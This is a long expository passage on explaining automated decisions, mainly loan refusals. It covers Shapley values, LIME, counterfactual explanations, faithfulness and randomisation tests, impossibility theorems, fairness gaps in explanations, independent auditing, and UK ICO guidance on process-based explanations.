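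In the most extreme case, the applicant had a seriously overdue account and was using 53% of her available credit. Compared with the random group, her late payments accounted for more than the whole gap in risk (1.87 against a gap of 1.76 on the model's scale), because other features counted in her favor. Her credit use made almost no difference. Everyone in the similar group had also paid late, but they used only 27% of their credit on average. Compared with that group, her credit use became the main reason (1.14), and the contribution of late payment fell to 0.61. An applicant who received only one of these explanations would not know that the other existed.

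American credit rules give lenders considerable freedom in choosing whom to compare an applicant with. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, cite an official interpretation that suggests using either people at or just above the passing score or all applicants. They warn that a lender who chooses what to disclose may choose in its own interest. At a minimum, a regulator should probably ask which comparison group the lender used and whether it applied the same policy to everyone.

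When features are correlated, the explanation also depends on how the missing features are filled in. Lundberg and Lee's original definition uses values that are likely given the known features. For example, a model might score applicants on income alone, in data where low incomes and poor districts always go together. The average score is 60, and an applicant with a low income in a poor district scores 40. Her score can be predicted from her district alone, so the original definition assigns 10 of her 20 lost points to income and 10 to district, which the model never uses. Interventional SHAP draws the missing features independently of the known ones and assigns all 20 points to income. Günther and colleagues describe it as the common version. It seems better for telling an applicant what the model did.

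Interventional SHAP runs the model on records that may not match any real person. A record might combine one person's card balance with another person's credit limit and a third person's percentage of credit used, even though the percentage is the balance divided by the limit. Sudjianto and Burakov avoid this by switching all three values together and giving them one joint number. This makes the reason vaguer, because the applicant cannot tell whether her balance was too high or her limit too low.

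### Counterfactual explanations

Someone who wants the loan may care more about reaching the cut-off than about how 40 points are divided up. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling people the smallest change that would have produced the result they wanted. An applicant refused with an income of £30,000 might learn that she would have got the loan with £45,000. The EU's highest court has since indicated that telling people what change would have altered the result can be an acceptable explanation.

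The inputs are the case, the model, the desired output and a measure of distance. The program looks for an altered case *x*′ that solves

min over *x*′, max over λ: λ [*f*(*x*′) − *y*′]² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

The first term is large when the altered case's score *f*(*x*′) is far from the target *y*′, and the second is large when the altered case is far from the real one. The program starts with a small λ, finds the best *x*′, and raises λ step by step until the score is close enough to the target. It repeats the search from several starting points because a single search may get stuck on a poor solution. The output is a short list of changed features with their new values.

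The loan example needs no search because it has only three alternatives to check. The applicant would have scored 45 with an ordinary income, 50 without the missed payment, and 60 with both changes. Either change alone would have got her the loan, so she has two counterfactual explanations to choose from.

Nobody could have worked this out from the attributions of −17.5 and −22.5. Suppose a rival lender's model gives the same score to people with both problems and to people with neither, but is harsher on those with only one:

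| | This lender | Rival lender |
|---|---|---|
| Score after repairing only the income | 45 (approve) | 30 (refuse) |
| Score after repairing only the payment record | 50 (approve) | 35 (refuse) |
| Score after repairing both | 60 (approve) | 60 (approve) |
| Attribution to income | −17.5 | −17.5 |
| Attribution to missed payment | −22.5 | −22.5 |

Two applicants can have identical attributions even though one needs to fix only one of two problems and the other has to fix both. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) show in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* that calculating Shapley values for the decision instead of the score does not solve this. They constructed one decision that either of two changes would reverse and another that required both changes, and the Shapley values were the same. In the second decision, a third feature contributed most to the score but could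 not affect the decision, because it changed the score only when the score was already past the cut-off.

Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, ran into the same problem using census data in place of job applications. He tried to find biased decisions by the share of total attribution that came from protected attributes, such as sex, and their proxies. This share ranked a biased decision above an unbiased one only 26.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing. When he instead reset those features to the advantaged group's values and ranked decisions by how much the score changed, the biased decision ranked higher 96.3% of the time. The second figure overstates how well the method works, because he defined a biased decision as one that the reset would reverse. Still, attributions can fail badly at this task, since a candidate far below the cut-off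 may have a large share and no prospect of a different result.

### Distance and permitted changes

The smallest change depends on how one compares a rise in income with the removal of a missed payment. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each feature by how much that feature typically varies, and adding up the results:

*d*(*x*, *x*′) = Σ |*x*ₖ − *x*′ₖ| / MADₖ

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance of people's values from the median value. Adding up absolute differences tends to give explanations that change only a few features, which makes them easier to read.

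Suppose the applicant earns 1,500 a month, an ordinary income starts at 1,900, and the MAD for income is 500. Raising her income to 1,900 is then a distance of 400/500 = 0.8. But if most applicants have no missed payments, the MAD for missed payments is zero, and the formula would require dividing by zero, so the lender has to choose its own scale. The nearest counterfactual is a higher income if the lender counts one missed payment as a distance of 1, but a clean record if it counts one as 0.5.

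Wachter and colleagues showed how much the choice of distance measure matters, using a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their previous grades, entrance exam scores and race. They asked what each student would need for an average prediction. For one student with a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3, a measure that ignored the features' different scales gave an impossible grade average of 8.4. The MAD measure kept the grade average at 2.7 and gave an exam score of 34.9. For the two black students, the counterfactuals also changed their race to white, which showed that the predictions depended on race.

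The researchers could discover this only because they allowed race to change. Developers often forbid changes to features that people cannot alter. Fernández-Loría and colleagues would let them assign a penalty to each change, with an infinite penalty for changing sex, since telling a man at high risk of a heart attack that he would be safer as a woman doesn't help him. These restrictions make explanations more useful as advice but less useful as evidence of discrimination. If a lender excludes sex from the permitted changes, its counterfactuals will never mention sex, even if sex determined the decision.

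Restrictions can also leave an applicant with no advice. She can dispute a missed payment that the bank recorded by mistake, but if she did miss it, she may only be able to wait until it disappears from her record. If the lender excludes past payments, the only counterfactual left is a rise in income. She needs a rise of about 27%, so if the lender also excludes rises of more than 25% as unrealistic, it has no counterfactual to offer her.

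When people change their circumstances, several features can change at once. Barocas and colleagues point out that someone who moves to a better-paid job also resets her length of employment, which may lower her score again. If she waits for a raise instead, she will also have been in the job longer, so she may need a smaller raise than the one given in the explanation. Wachter and colleagues deliberately left out such causal connections because they are difficult to model and explain. Leaving them out is reasonable for someone checking her file for errors, since a correction changes only the wrong entry, but riskier for someone using the explanation to plan her next two years.

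Exceeding the target can also do harm if the model is irregular. Günther and colleagues illustrate this with a tree ensemble in which going further in the recommended direction turned the approval back into a refusal. They propose an "explanation card" on which the provider states the limits of its advice. In one example, a model trained on German credit data refused an applicant who had no savings. According to the card, the applicant should save 100 Deutschmarks, and any larger sum would also work as long as the applicant did not open a checking account, but a change of job or in the number of dependants might alter the result. Günther and colleagues also proved that a counterfactual which holds only at a single point, with no region of stability around it or around the applicant, gives no reliable information about how the model behaves.

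### Which explanation for whom

*The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues, 2026) lists five groups with an interest in explanations: users, developers, affected people, the organisations that deploy a system, and regulators. Their needs differ enough that one method will rarely serve them all.

A developer who wants to know how the model behaves around a case can use LIME to get a quick answer, which may expose an absurd rule. A loan officer or regulator may want to know how much each feature contributed to the gap between this applicant and people who passed. Shapley values suit that purpose if the lender specifies which people were used for the comparison. LIME suits it less well because a local linear model may fit poorly when the refused and accepted cases are far apart, as Nair and colleagues observe.

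A refused applicant usually gains most from being given more than one counterfactual. But counterfactuals can omit what counted most against her, and she has a claim to that information too. According to Barocas and colleagues, the reasons that American lenders must give tend to identify an applicant's worst deficiencies, while counterfactuals identify requirements she narrowly missed and could still meet. They see giving the main reasons as a matter of justice, because a person deserves to know what dominated the decision, and giving counterfactuals as practical help.

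An analyst might also ask whether a feature adds information about default that the rest of the file lacks. Sudjianto and Burakov compare the predicted risk with and without the feature. If people with an otherwise identical file default 10% of the time, and adding the applicant's card debts raises the estimate to 20%, her odds of default rise by a factor of 2.25. This comparison helps a lender decide whether to include a feature in the model. They stress that it does not explain a refusal, because the score may rely heavily on a feature that adds little new information.

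Organisations can combine the methods. The 2026 fraud study applied SHAP, LIME, counterfactuals, extracted rules and a search for similar past cases to the same kind of blocked transaction. Other methods trace a decision back to the training examples that influenced it. Researchers use separate tests to check whether any of these outputs accurately reflect the model.

Much of the recent work concerns counterfactuals. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) finds that nearly all existing tools show which changes would be enough to alter the result, but not which changes are necessary. *P²CE* searches only plausible cases for the best compromises between competing aims, such as changing few features and changing them only slightly. *Class-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Counterfactual Explanation Generation* (2026) trains a program to propose the changes. On several datasets,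 including one on credit defaults, the program's proposals altered fewer features than those of two older tools, but about 1% of the program's proposals failed to change the model's output. A lender can catch those failures by running the model on the proposed changes before sending the explanation.

A harder problem is that the lender may have replaced the model by the time the applicant has raised her income. *ElliCE* (2026) and *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity* (2026) both look for changes that would succeed under many equally accurate models, not just the current one. The applicant will generally have to change more to follow such advice, since it has to satisfy the strictest of those models, but she can rely on it for longer.

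## Whether explanations match what the model did

The lender can send the refused applicant a list of feature contributions or a counterfactual, but either could misdescribe the model. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model did. If her letter names the wrong feature, she will try to fix the wrong thing, and a regulator who reads it will look for the wrong fault.

### Measuring faithfulness

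Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, define faithfulness for explanations that, like LIME's, amount to a simple rule for the cases in some region around the applicant. The local loss is the probability that the rule and the black box disagree about a case from that region:

local loss = P[ *g*(*x*′) ≠ *f*(*x*′) | *x*′ in *R* ]

Here *f* is the black box's decision, *g* is the simple rule's decision and *R* is the region. An auditor chooses a tolerance, say 5%, and counts the applicants whose local loss is at or above it. A lower count means the explanations are more faithful.

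The LIME formula for the refused applicant has a local loss of zero. It gives the four applicants in the loan example 68, 47, 42 and 21 points, while the black box gives them 60, 50, 45 and 20. All four scores are wrong, but the formula approves and refuses the same people as the black box. Someone who used the SHAP values as a points table would get a decision wrong. Subtracting 22.5 from 60 for a missed payment leaves 37.5, a refusal, but the model gives that applicant 45 and approves him. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg leave SHAP values outside their definition because they don't include a region or a rule.

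An explanation can also have a local loss of zero and still be worthless. If the region contains only the applicant, any rule that repeats her refusal matches the model exactly, but she learns nothing new from it.

Checking whether an explanation gives the model's actual reasons is harder than checking whether it matches the model's decisions. Researchers can do it when they already know how the model works, such as when it is a short linear formula. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) points out that this knowledge is usually missing for the complex models people want explained. Another approach is to remove the features that an explanation ranks highest, retrain the model, and see how much its accuracy falls. But outsiders can rarely retrain a lender's model, and the retrained model is no longer the one that refused the applicant.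 Much of the research therefore looks for signs that an explanation is unfaithful, using tests that any faithful explanation should pass.

### Randomisation tests

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, devised two tests of this kind for saliency maps, which highlight the pixels in an image that supposedly mattered to a network's output. In the first test, the researchers replaced the network's trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and recomputed the map each time. This destroys what the network had learned, so a faithful map should change. In the second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels, and compared its maps with those of a properly trained network.

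Plain gradient maps, which show how strongly each pixel affects the output, passed, as did GradCAM, which works from the network's last image-processing layer. Guided Backpropagation and a hybrid of it with GradCAM failed because their maps stayed the same however much of the network the researchers randomised. Some other methods gave mixed results. In one example, the outline of a bird remained visible in their maps, even though the pattern of positive and negative values no longer correlated with the original.

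People may have trusted the failing methods because some of the maps seemed to trace the outlines in the picture. These maps looked strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without using any trained model. A map that outlines a bird looks like a good explanation of why the network recognised a bird, even if it has nothing to do with the network.

The tests have since become fairly routine. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method it tried that leaves gradients unmodified, including a variant of SHAP, responded to random weights. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended the tests to networks that locate objects, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) used the first test to check its own new method. But the tests detect only explanations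 that ignore the model. LIME and SHAP calculate their numbers from the model's outputs, so they would presumably pass the tests when applied to the lender's ensemble, but their numbers could still mislead the applicant.

### Methods that disagree

Disagreement between explanation methods about the same prediction is another warning sign. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had run into disagreements. One recalled a loan denial for which bankruptcy counted towards the denial in one explanation and against it in another.

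Nearly all of them thought it pointless to compare the raw numbers, because the methods use different scales. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order, and with what sign. LIME and SHAP agree on all three for the refused applicant. In both explanations, the missed payment ranks first and income second, and both features count against her.

Real models with more features produced much less agreement. The researchers compared six methods, including LIME and SHAP, on four datasets. One of their models was a neural network that predicted COMPAS risk categories from seven features. In 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings of the features tended to run in opposite directions for several defendants. Disagreement was stronger on German credit data, which have 20 features, and stronger still on news text. It was at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic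 regression, a simple linear model.

Some of this disagreement is harmless, since the methods measure different things. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change in a feature, while a Shapley value is the feature's share of the difference between the prediction and a baseline. But people have to choose one explanation to act on, and participants in one study chose for poor reasons. Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations to about two dozen researchers and practitioners, who chose SHAP in two thirds of the disagreements that involved it. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or publication date, and another third were that the explanation matched their intuition. Of the 14 participants who had met such disagreements in their own work, seven relied on their own rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and only two proposed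 measuring faithfulness.

Choosing between explanations by intuition is especially bad for fairness. A loan officer who expects income to matter will be inclined to discard an explanation based on postcode, even though it might have exposed a proxy for a protected characteristic.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) tries to remove the conflict by training the model so that different explanation methods agree. The loan officer would then not have to choose between explanations, and the resulting models may be easier to explain. But agreement is weak evidence that the explanations match what the model did, because two methods can miss the same thing.

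### The impossibility theorems

Several theorems limit what better explanation methods can achieve. The best known is in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* by Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), published in PNAS in 2024. It applies to attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the numbers it assigns to features add up to the difference between the output and the baseline. It is linear if, whenever features do not interact, each gets the number it would get alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks, have both properties.

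Suppose that two lenders use income alone and explain the applicant's score by comparison with someone who earns 1,900 a month:

| Monthly income | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 (the applicant) | 20 | 20 |
| 1,600 | 30 | 10 |
| 1,900 (the reference) | 60 | 60 |
| Attribution to income | −40 | −40 |

Completeness requires both attributions to be −40, because only one feature can account for the 40 points. Yet a raise of 100 would add 10 points to her score under Model C and subtract 10 under Model D. She cannot tell from the attribution which model she faces, because it depends on what the model does at 1,900 as well as what it does near her. More generally, the theorem shows that for any two kinds of behaviour near the applicant, there are models that differ in exactly that way but have the same attribution.

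Bilodeau and colleagues express the result in the language of medical tests. Sensitivity is the chance of detecting a behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the chance of correctly reporting its absence, each for the least favourable model. For any test based only on these attributions,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

If a test always has at least a 90% chance of detecting that a raise would hurt, it must also have at least a 90% chance of a false alarm for some model. Guessing at random without the explanation could do as well.

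The theorem holds under two conditions. First, the feature must be able to take many values, and the baseline must include some outside the neighbourhood, so the theorem doesn't cover a yes/no feature such as a missed payment. Second, the family of possible models must be flexible enough to bend as Model D does. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition, but linear models don't, and most attribution methods give the right answer for them.

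The result concerns the worst case, and training may rarely produce a model as perverse as Model D. The researchers therefore trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approval. They tested whether explanation methods could show if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and gradients sometimes did much better on tables, but not on images. For a lender, these findings are more troubling than the worst-case result because they concern ordinary trained networks.

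Their alternative is to drop the general-purpose explanation and put the specific question to the model by running it repeatedly. Suppose a feature can move by up to δ, the output can change no faster than *L* times the change in the feature, and only output changes of at least ε matter. Then *n* runs at random values detect a feature that matters with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε/(*L*δ))ⁿ

With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and *L* = 1, five runs are enough for a 92% chance. For ten features changing together, the researchers estimate that roughly 20,000 runs are needed. The formula doesn't apply to tree ensembles, because their scores jump at thresholds, but they are easier to test. If the lender's trees contain 300 income thresholds, one run in each of the 301 resulting intervals shows the entire effect of income on this applicant's score.

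Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, reach a similar conclusion for more kinds of explanation. They test whether an explanation narrows down how the model could treat other people, beyond what the prediction already reveals. SHAP values fail this test if the model may be a decision tree of any depth, and counterfactuals fail it if the model may be any smooth function. Both become informative once the recipient knows that the model is simple enough, for example that its trees are shallow or that its output changes slowly. An explanation can therefore be true of the applicant and still support no conclusion about anyone else. This gives Rudin's case for interpretable models some theoretical support, but it also suggests an easier remedy: the lender could publish a guarantee about the model's complexity along with the explanation.

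In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) give a four-line, computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful to each model, stable when the model is retrained, and complete, meaning that it ranks every feature. Equally good models can rely on different members of a correlated pair, such as income and the ratio of debt to income. A ranking that is faithful to each model must then change between models, which makes it unstable. The only way to avoid this is to declare the features tied, which makes the ranking incomplete. The researchers found unstable rankings on 68% of 77 public datasets.

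Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging SHAP values over 25 or more retrained models and reporting ties where they occur. This suits a report on what generally predicts default, but it is less suitable for a refusal letter, because the refusal came from one particular model and an average over 25 others may not describe it. They accept that SHAP correctly calculates Shapley values for each model, so their theorem is mainly a warning against treating one model's ranking as a lasting fact about credit. They apply the same warning to audits that use SHAP to look for proxies, because which of two correlated features appears to be a proxy may depend on the random numbers used in training.

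### Explanations that are worse for some groups

An average can also conceal large differences between groups. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured how often simple explanation models gave the same prediction as the black box, a quantity they call fidelity. They used four datasets, two types of black box and four explanation methods. The table shows how far LIME's fidelity for the worst-served group fell below the average, in percentage points:

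| Prediction | Groups | Neural network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income | Sex | 6.9 | 0.8 |
| Passing the bar exam | Race | 21.4 | 2.0 |
| Death in intensive care | Sex | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Reoffending | Race | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The gaps were small in most settings and very large in one. Average fidelity was above 85% in every setting, so the average alone would have made the bar exam explanations look acceptable. The gaps were smaller for logistic regression, probably because LIME's linear formula suits a linear model.

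The group with the least faithful explanations was not always a minority. In the income data, fidelity differed by 20.6 points between men and women, three times the 6.9 points in the table. Both figures can be correct only if the sex with lower fidelity made up about two thirds of the people, and men are the larger group in that dataset.

SHAP had no fidelity gap between groups when it used every feature, because its contributions add up to the model's output by construction and so reproduce every prediction. Bilodeau and colleagues found SHAP close to guessing on questions about how networks behave, yet it would have scored perfectly on this measure of fidelity. When Balagopalan and colleagues limited SHAP to fewer features, as people often do to keep explanations readable, it showed gaps too.

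Unequal fidelity can also make a model look more or less fair than it is. Suppose a black box approves 50% of men and 50% of women, but the explanation model approves 5 points too many men and 5 points too few women. The explanation would then show a 10-point gap that the black box does not have. In another case, similar errors could cancel out a real gap.

Giving extra weight to the cases that LIME's local models got wrong reduced the fidelity gaps for neural networks on three of the four datasets, but balancing the groups in the data used to build decision-tree explanations mostly made no significant difference. To estimate the harm, the researchers simulated a law school admissions officer who relies on a model and its explanations. Larger fidelity gaps led to larger differences in accuracy between his decisions about men and women, and the estimated total was more than 200 wrong decisions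 among 60,000 applicants. The researchers took the officer's behaviour from studies of a different task, so the direction of the effect is more believable than the estimated number of errors.

Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, survey more than 300 publications and propose a general condition: among people who are alike in every relevant respect, the distribution of explanations should not depend on a protected attribute. They give several reasons why it might. Proxies can carry group membership into the attributions, local approximations tend to be worse for people whose records resemble few others in the data, and advice that is easy for one group to follow may be hard for another. They also require that every group be equally able to understand an explanation and act on it, which they say no existing metric captures.

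Their condition helps detect differences but doesn't identify their cause. If a lender's model penalizes debt more heavily in women, faithful explanations will show this and so violate the condition. The fault would lie in the model, and making the explanations more equal would hide it. A lender could also satisfy the condition by sending everybody the same uninformative letter. An auditor therefore needs to measure faithfulness within each group before drawing conclusions from differences between groups.

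### Independent access

An organisation can also deliberately produce an explanation that conceals its model's reliance on a protected attribute. Refused applicants might hope to expose this by pooling their letters and checking whether the explanations fit the decisions.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg proved that this usually requires an impractical number of letters, because applicants need several cases from the small region where an explanation holds to check it. Suppose a lender uses ten independent, evenly spread features, and each explanation covers a fifth of the range of every feature. The region then contains about one applicant in ten million (0.2¹⁰), so even a very large campaign would probably not find a second person in it. The researchers conclude that in typical high-dimensional settings, groups of users can never audit such explanations, even if an advocacy organisation coordinates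 them.

Their answer is an independent auditor with access to the model itself, and possibly to the training data. An auditor who can run the model doesn't have to wait for a suitable applicant, because she can change the postcode in the refused applicant's record and look at the new score. With the training data, she could also retrain the model and apply randomisation tests. She should first rerun a sample of logged decisions to confirm that the model she received is the one the lender uses.

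Companies are likely to resist publishing their models in full because the models are valuable, but they can give an auditor confidential access. Popoola and Sheppard warn that explanation methods that use only a model's inputs and outputs can never certify that its reasoning is fair. That is a reason to let auditors do more than run the model, though running it can still answer narrower questions, such as whether an applicant's postcode changed her result.

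### Whether approximate explanations are good enough for debugging

Defenders of post-hoc explanations reply that an imperfect approximation can still be useful to developers. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* treats explanations as signals to use alongside other checks, and even Günther and colleagues allow that their negative results may matter little for exploring data or debugging code. LIME, for example, revealed that a text classifier relied on words like "Posting". A developer who gets a false lead can run the model, see that the feature makes no difference, and move on after losing perhaps an hour, but an applicant can't test an explanation this way.

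This defence is sound for some methods, but the evidence does not support it for all. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the methods that failed their tests cannot help with debugging, because they would produce the same picture for a broken network as for a working one. One of the two tasks on which SHAP did little better than guessing was detecting whether an output is sensitive to a feature. A developer needs to know this when checking whether a model uses a feature it should ignore.

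Common explanation tools also lacked functions specifically for finding unfairness. In *Can Explainable AI Explain Unfairness?*, Alikhademi, Drobina and Richardson (2021) used the COMPAS data to apply a checklist to four tools, including LIME and IBM's AI Explainability 360. All four could identify influential features. None had a function for examining the effect of attributes the user had marked as sensitive, or for detecting faults introduced during data preparation, and only IBM's took any account of whether accuracy was equal between groups. The checklist records only whether a function exists, not how well it works, and the tools may have improved since.

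The defence also covers only one of the two possible errors. If the explanation lists a feature the model didn't use, a developer will investigate it and discover the mistake. But if the model uses postcode and the explanation omits it, nothing prompts her to investigate, and the lender keeps using the model.

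## Explaining the human decisions around a system

Even a perfectly faithful explanation of the refused applicant's score would leave out the human choices behind the system. A process explanation describes those choices. It covers the three matters that the EU's ethics guidelines list under human decisions: the system's design, the rationale for deploying it, and its influence on the organisation's decisions.

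### Design

The most important design choice is often what the model predicts. A lender wants to avoid losing money, but it can use its records to measure that risk in several ways: whether a borrower ever paid late, whether she fell 90 days behind within a year, or whether the lender wrote off the loan. A nurse with irregular shifts might pay late twice and still repay everything. She would count as a bad borrower by the first measure but a good one by the last, so models trained on these two measures could score people like her very differently. Explanations of both scores might list the same features, such as income and payment history, without including the choice of measure.

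The lender should also say which years its loan records cover, who labelled them, and how it dealt with applicants it had refused, since it never saw whether they would have repaid. It should also say how much accuracy the model loses without a contentious feature such as postcode.

The cut-off looks technical but usually comes from a calculation about money. Suppose a repaid loan earns the lender 300 and a default costs it 2,700. If an applicant's probability of default is *p*, the lender expects to gain 300(1 − *p*) − 2,700*p*, which is positive when

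*p* < 300 / (300 + 2,700) = 10%

If a score of 40 corresponds to a 10% risk of default, the lender puts its cut-off there. But this calculation leaves out the harm a refusal does to the applicant. If the lender also counted a harm of 200 whenever it refused someone who would have repaid, it would accept risks of up to 15.6%. A feature attribution cannot reveal this choice, because the model gives an applicant the same score of 20 wherever the lender sets the cut-off.

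Finally, someone decided that the model had passed its tests. The account should list the groups the testers compared, the error rates they used, and the position of the person who approved the results.

### Rationale

A lender that justifies its model by citing lower costs or fewer defaults should also say what it compared the model with, such as loan officers working alone or a points scorecard. Rudin suggests comparing a model's accuracy with that of interpretable models, which would provide part of the answer. If the lender's ensemble ranks borrowers only slightly better than a scorecard that applicants could check themselves, the lender has to defend giving up the scorecard for that small gain.

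Writing down the purpose in advance also makes it easier to notice when the use changes. A lender might build a model to screen small loans and later use the scores to choose customers for debt collection, which nobody tested it for. Failing to specify a purpose can also lead to fines. The Dutch Tax Administration paid €3.7 million in fines over FSV, a blacklist of suspected fraudsters. *Tax Administration fined for fraud ‘black list’*, a notice from the European Data Protection Board, lists €750,000 for not specifying the list's purpose in advance and €450,000 for waiting over a year to ask the internal privacy supervisor how to assess the risks.

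### Influence

A model's output can decide a case, rank it against others, filter out cases that nobody then reads, or advise a person who reads every case. Organisations often misjudge which of these their own system does. The ICO spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. In *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO reports that most employers thought their recruitment tools only supported decisions, but the evidence indicated that the tools were making them.

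In one of the ICO's examples, a tool rates candidates red, amber or green, and the hiring manager was trained to review everyone. In practice she concentrates on the greens and glances at the reds before rejecting them. She therefore uses the score as advice on the green candidates, but it determines the outcome for the red ones, even though she clicks the button in both cases. The employer cannot count the specialists who set the tool's weights as human involvement, because they did so before any of these candidates applied.

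An organisation can measure influence in several ways. The simplest is the override rate, the share of cases in which staff depart from the model's recommendation. Suppose the lender's officers handled 1,000 applications last year:

| Model's recommendation | Applications | Overruled by an officer | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 600 | 22 | 3.7% |
| Refuse | 400 | 8 | 2.0% |
| All | 1,000 | 30 | 3.0% |

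The refused applicant should ask for the second row, since the overall rate mostly reflects officers turning down people the model had approved. The lender should also calculate the rate separately for men and women, in case officers make exceptions mainly for one of them. The lender must count everyone the model scored. An employer that counted only the files its managers opened, for example, would omit everyone the tool had filtered out.

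Override rates can be very low in practice. From 2014 Poland used a questionnaire-based system to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the profile, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, found that they did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. In 2019 the ICO recommended that organisations' monitoring should flag reviewers who routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they really assessed its outputs, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019).

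A low override rate is still ambiguous, because the officers might have reached the same decisions without the model. To find out, the lender can hide the score from officers in a random half of cases and compare how often their decisions match the model's recommendation:

influence = P(match | score shown) − P(match | score hidden)

If officers' decisions match the system's recommendation in 97% of cases when they see the score and 80% when they don't, the score changed at least 17% of decisions. The share could be higher because some officers may have moved away from the recommendation after seeing it, offsetting some of the movement towards it. If the decisions matched in 97% of cases either way, the score would have had little or no net effect, even though the override rate is 3% in both scenarios.

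Lenders that are reluctant to hide scores from their staff can ask officers to write down a provisional decision before seeing the score, though officers may then stick to what they wrote. Or they can compare past applicants who scored just above and just below the cut-off, whose finances should be nearly identical. If officers approved 90% of people who scored 40 and 10% of those who scored 39, they were probably treating the cut-off as a rule.

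### The UK guidance and its six types

The most detailed official advice on all this is the guidance that the ICO wrote with the Alan Turing Institute. The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?*, one of its chapters, distinguishes process-based explanations, which concern how an organisation designed and governs a system, from outcome-based explanations, which concern a particular decision. It then applies the distinction to six types of explanation. For the refused applicant they might contain the following:

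| Type | Process-based | Outcome-based |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale | How the lender chose a model and explanation method suited to loan decisions | How her income and missed payment led to a score of 20 |
| Responsibility | Who built, approved and runs the model | Whom to ask for a human review and how long it takes |
| Data | Where the loan records came from and how the lender checked them | What information it used about her and from which sources |
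| Fairness | Steps taken against bias and the results of fairness tests | Whether similar people of another sex or ethnicity got the same decision |
| Safety and performance | How the lender tests and monitors accuracy, reliability, security and robustness | Assurance that the system was working properly when it scored her |
| Impact | What harm the lender foresaw and how it will watch for it | What the refusal means for her and what could have changed it |

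In the EU guidelines, "rationale" means the reason for deploying the system, but in the British guidance it mainly means the reasons for a decision. None of the six types of explanation in the British guidance is devoted to why an organisation uses AI at all. The closest is safety and performance, where an organisation can justify its type of system by comparing it with other systems or human decision makers. No type is devoted to the system's influence on decisions either, though where people are meaningfully involved, the organisation must explain how and why they reached their judgement with the system's help.

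The fairness type is the most ambitious, since it would tell the applicant how the lender treated others like her. The suggested method is to check whether someone with similar characteristics but a different ethnicity or gender would get the same decision. If the model never receives ethnicity, though, changing it will alter nothing, and the applicant will get a reassuring answer even if her postcode acts as a proxy. (The guidance also contains a slip on accuracy: it recommends maximising precision to reduce false negatives, but precision measures how many of the model's positive results are correct, so it concerns false positives.)

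The guidance is not binding, and in *Part 1 The basics of explaining AI* the ICO describes it as good practice rather than a statutory code. It originated in a recommendation from a 2017 independent review of the British AI industry. It was still online in July 2026, but the page for *Explaining decisions made with AI* has carried a notice that the guidance is under review because of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The ICO does not list it among its guidance in development.

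The ICO has concentrated instead on decisions made without meaningful human involvement. On 31 March it published a draft on these decisions, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), which it will use to prepare a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. Courts will have to take that code into account where it is relevant, as the law firm Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) explains. In mid-November the ICO's report on advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still described its new AI guidance as "forthcoming". The older guidance also covers decisions in which AI only assists, so if the ICO withdraws it, the code will need to cover those decisions too.

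### Model cards, datasheets, assessments and registers

Several standard documents contain parts of a process explanation. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in 2019 as a short description of a trained model, including its intended uses, training and test data, and performance for different groups. Timnit Gebru and colleagues had proposed the datasheet a year earlier to explain why a dataset was created, how its creators collected and labelled it, and what it should not be used for. An impact assessment describes a planned use of a system and the harm it might do. A public register lists the systems an organisation uses.

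| Document | Design | Rationale | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | Data, tests and results by group | Intended uses, seldom the alternatives | Seldom |
| Datasheet | Collection, labelling and cleaning of data | Why the dataset exists | No |
| Impact assessment | Main choices and their risks | Yes | Yes, if the form asks |
| Public register | Summary | Summary | Summary |

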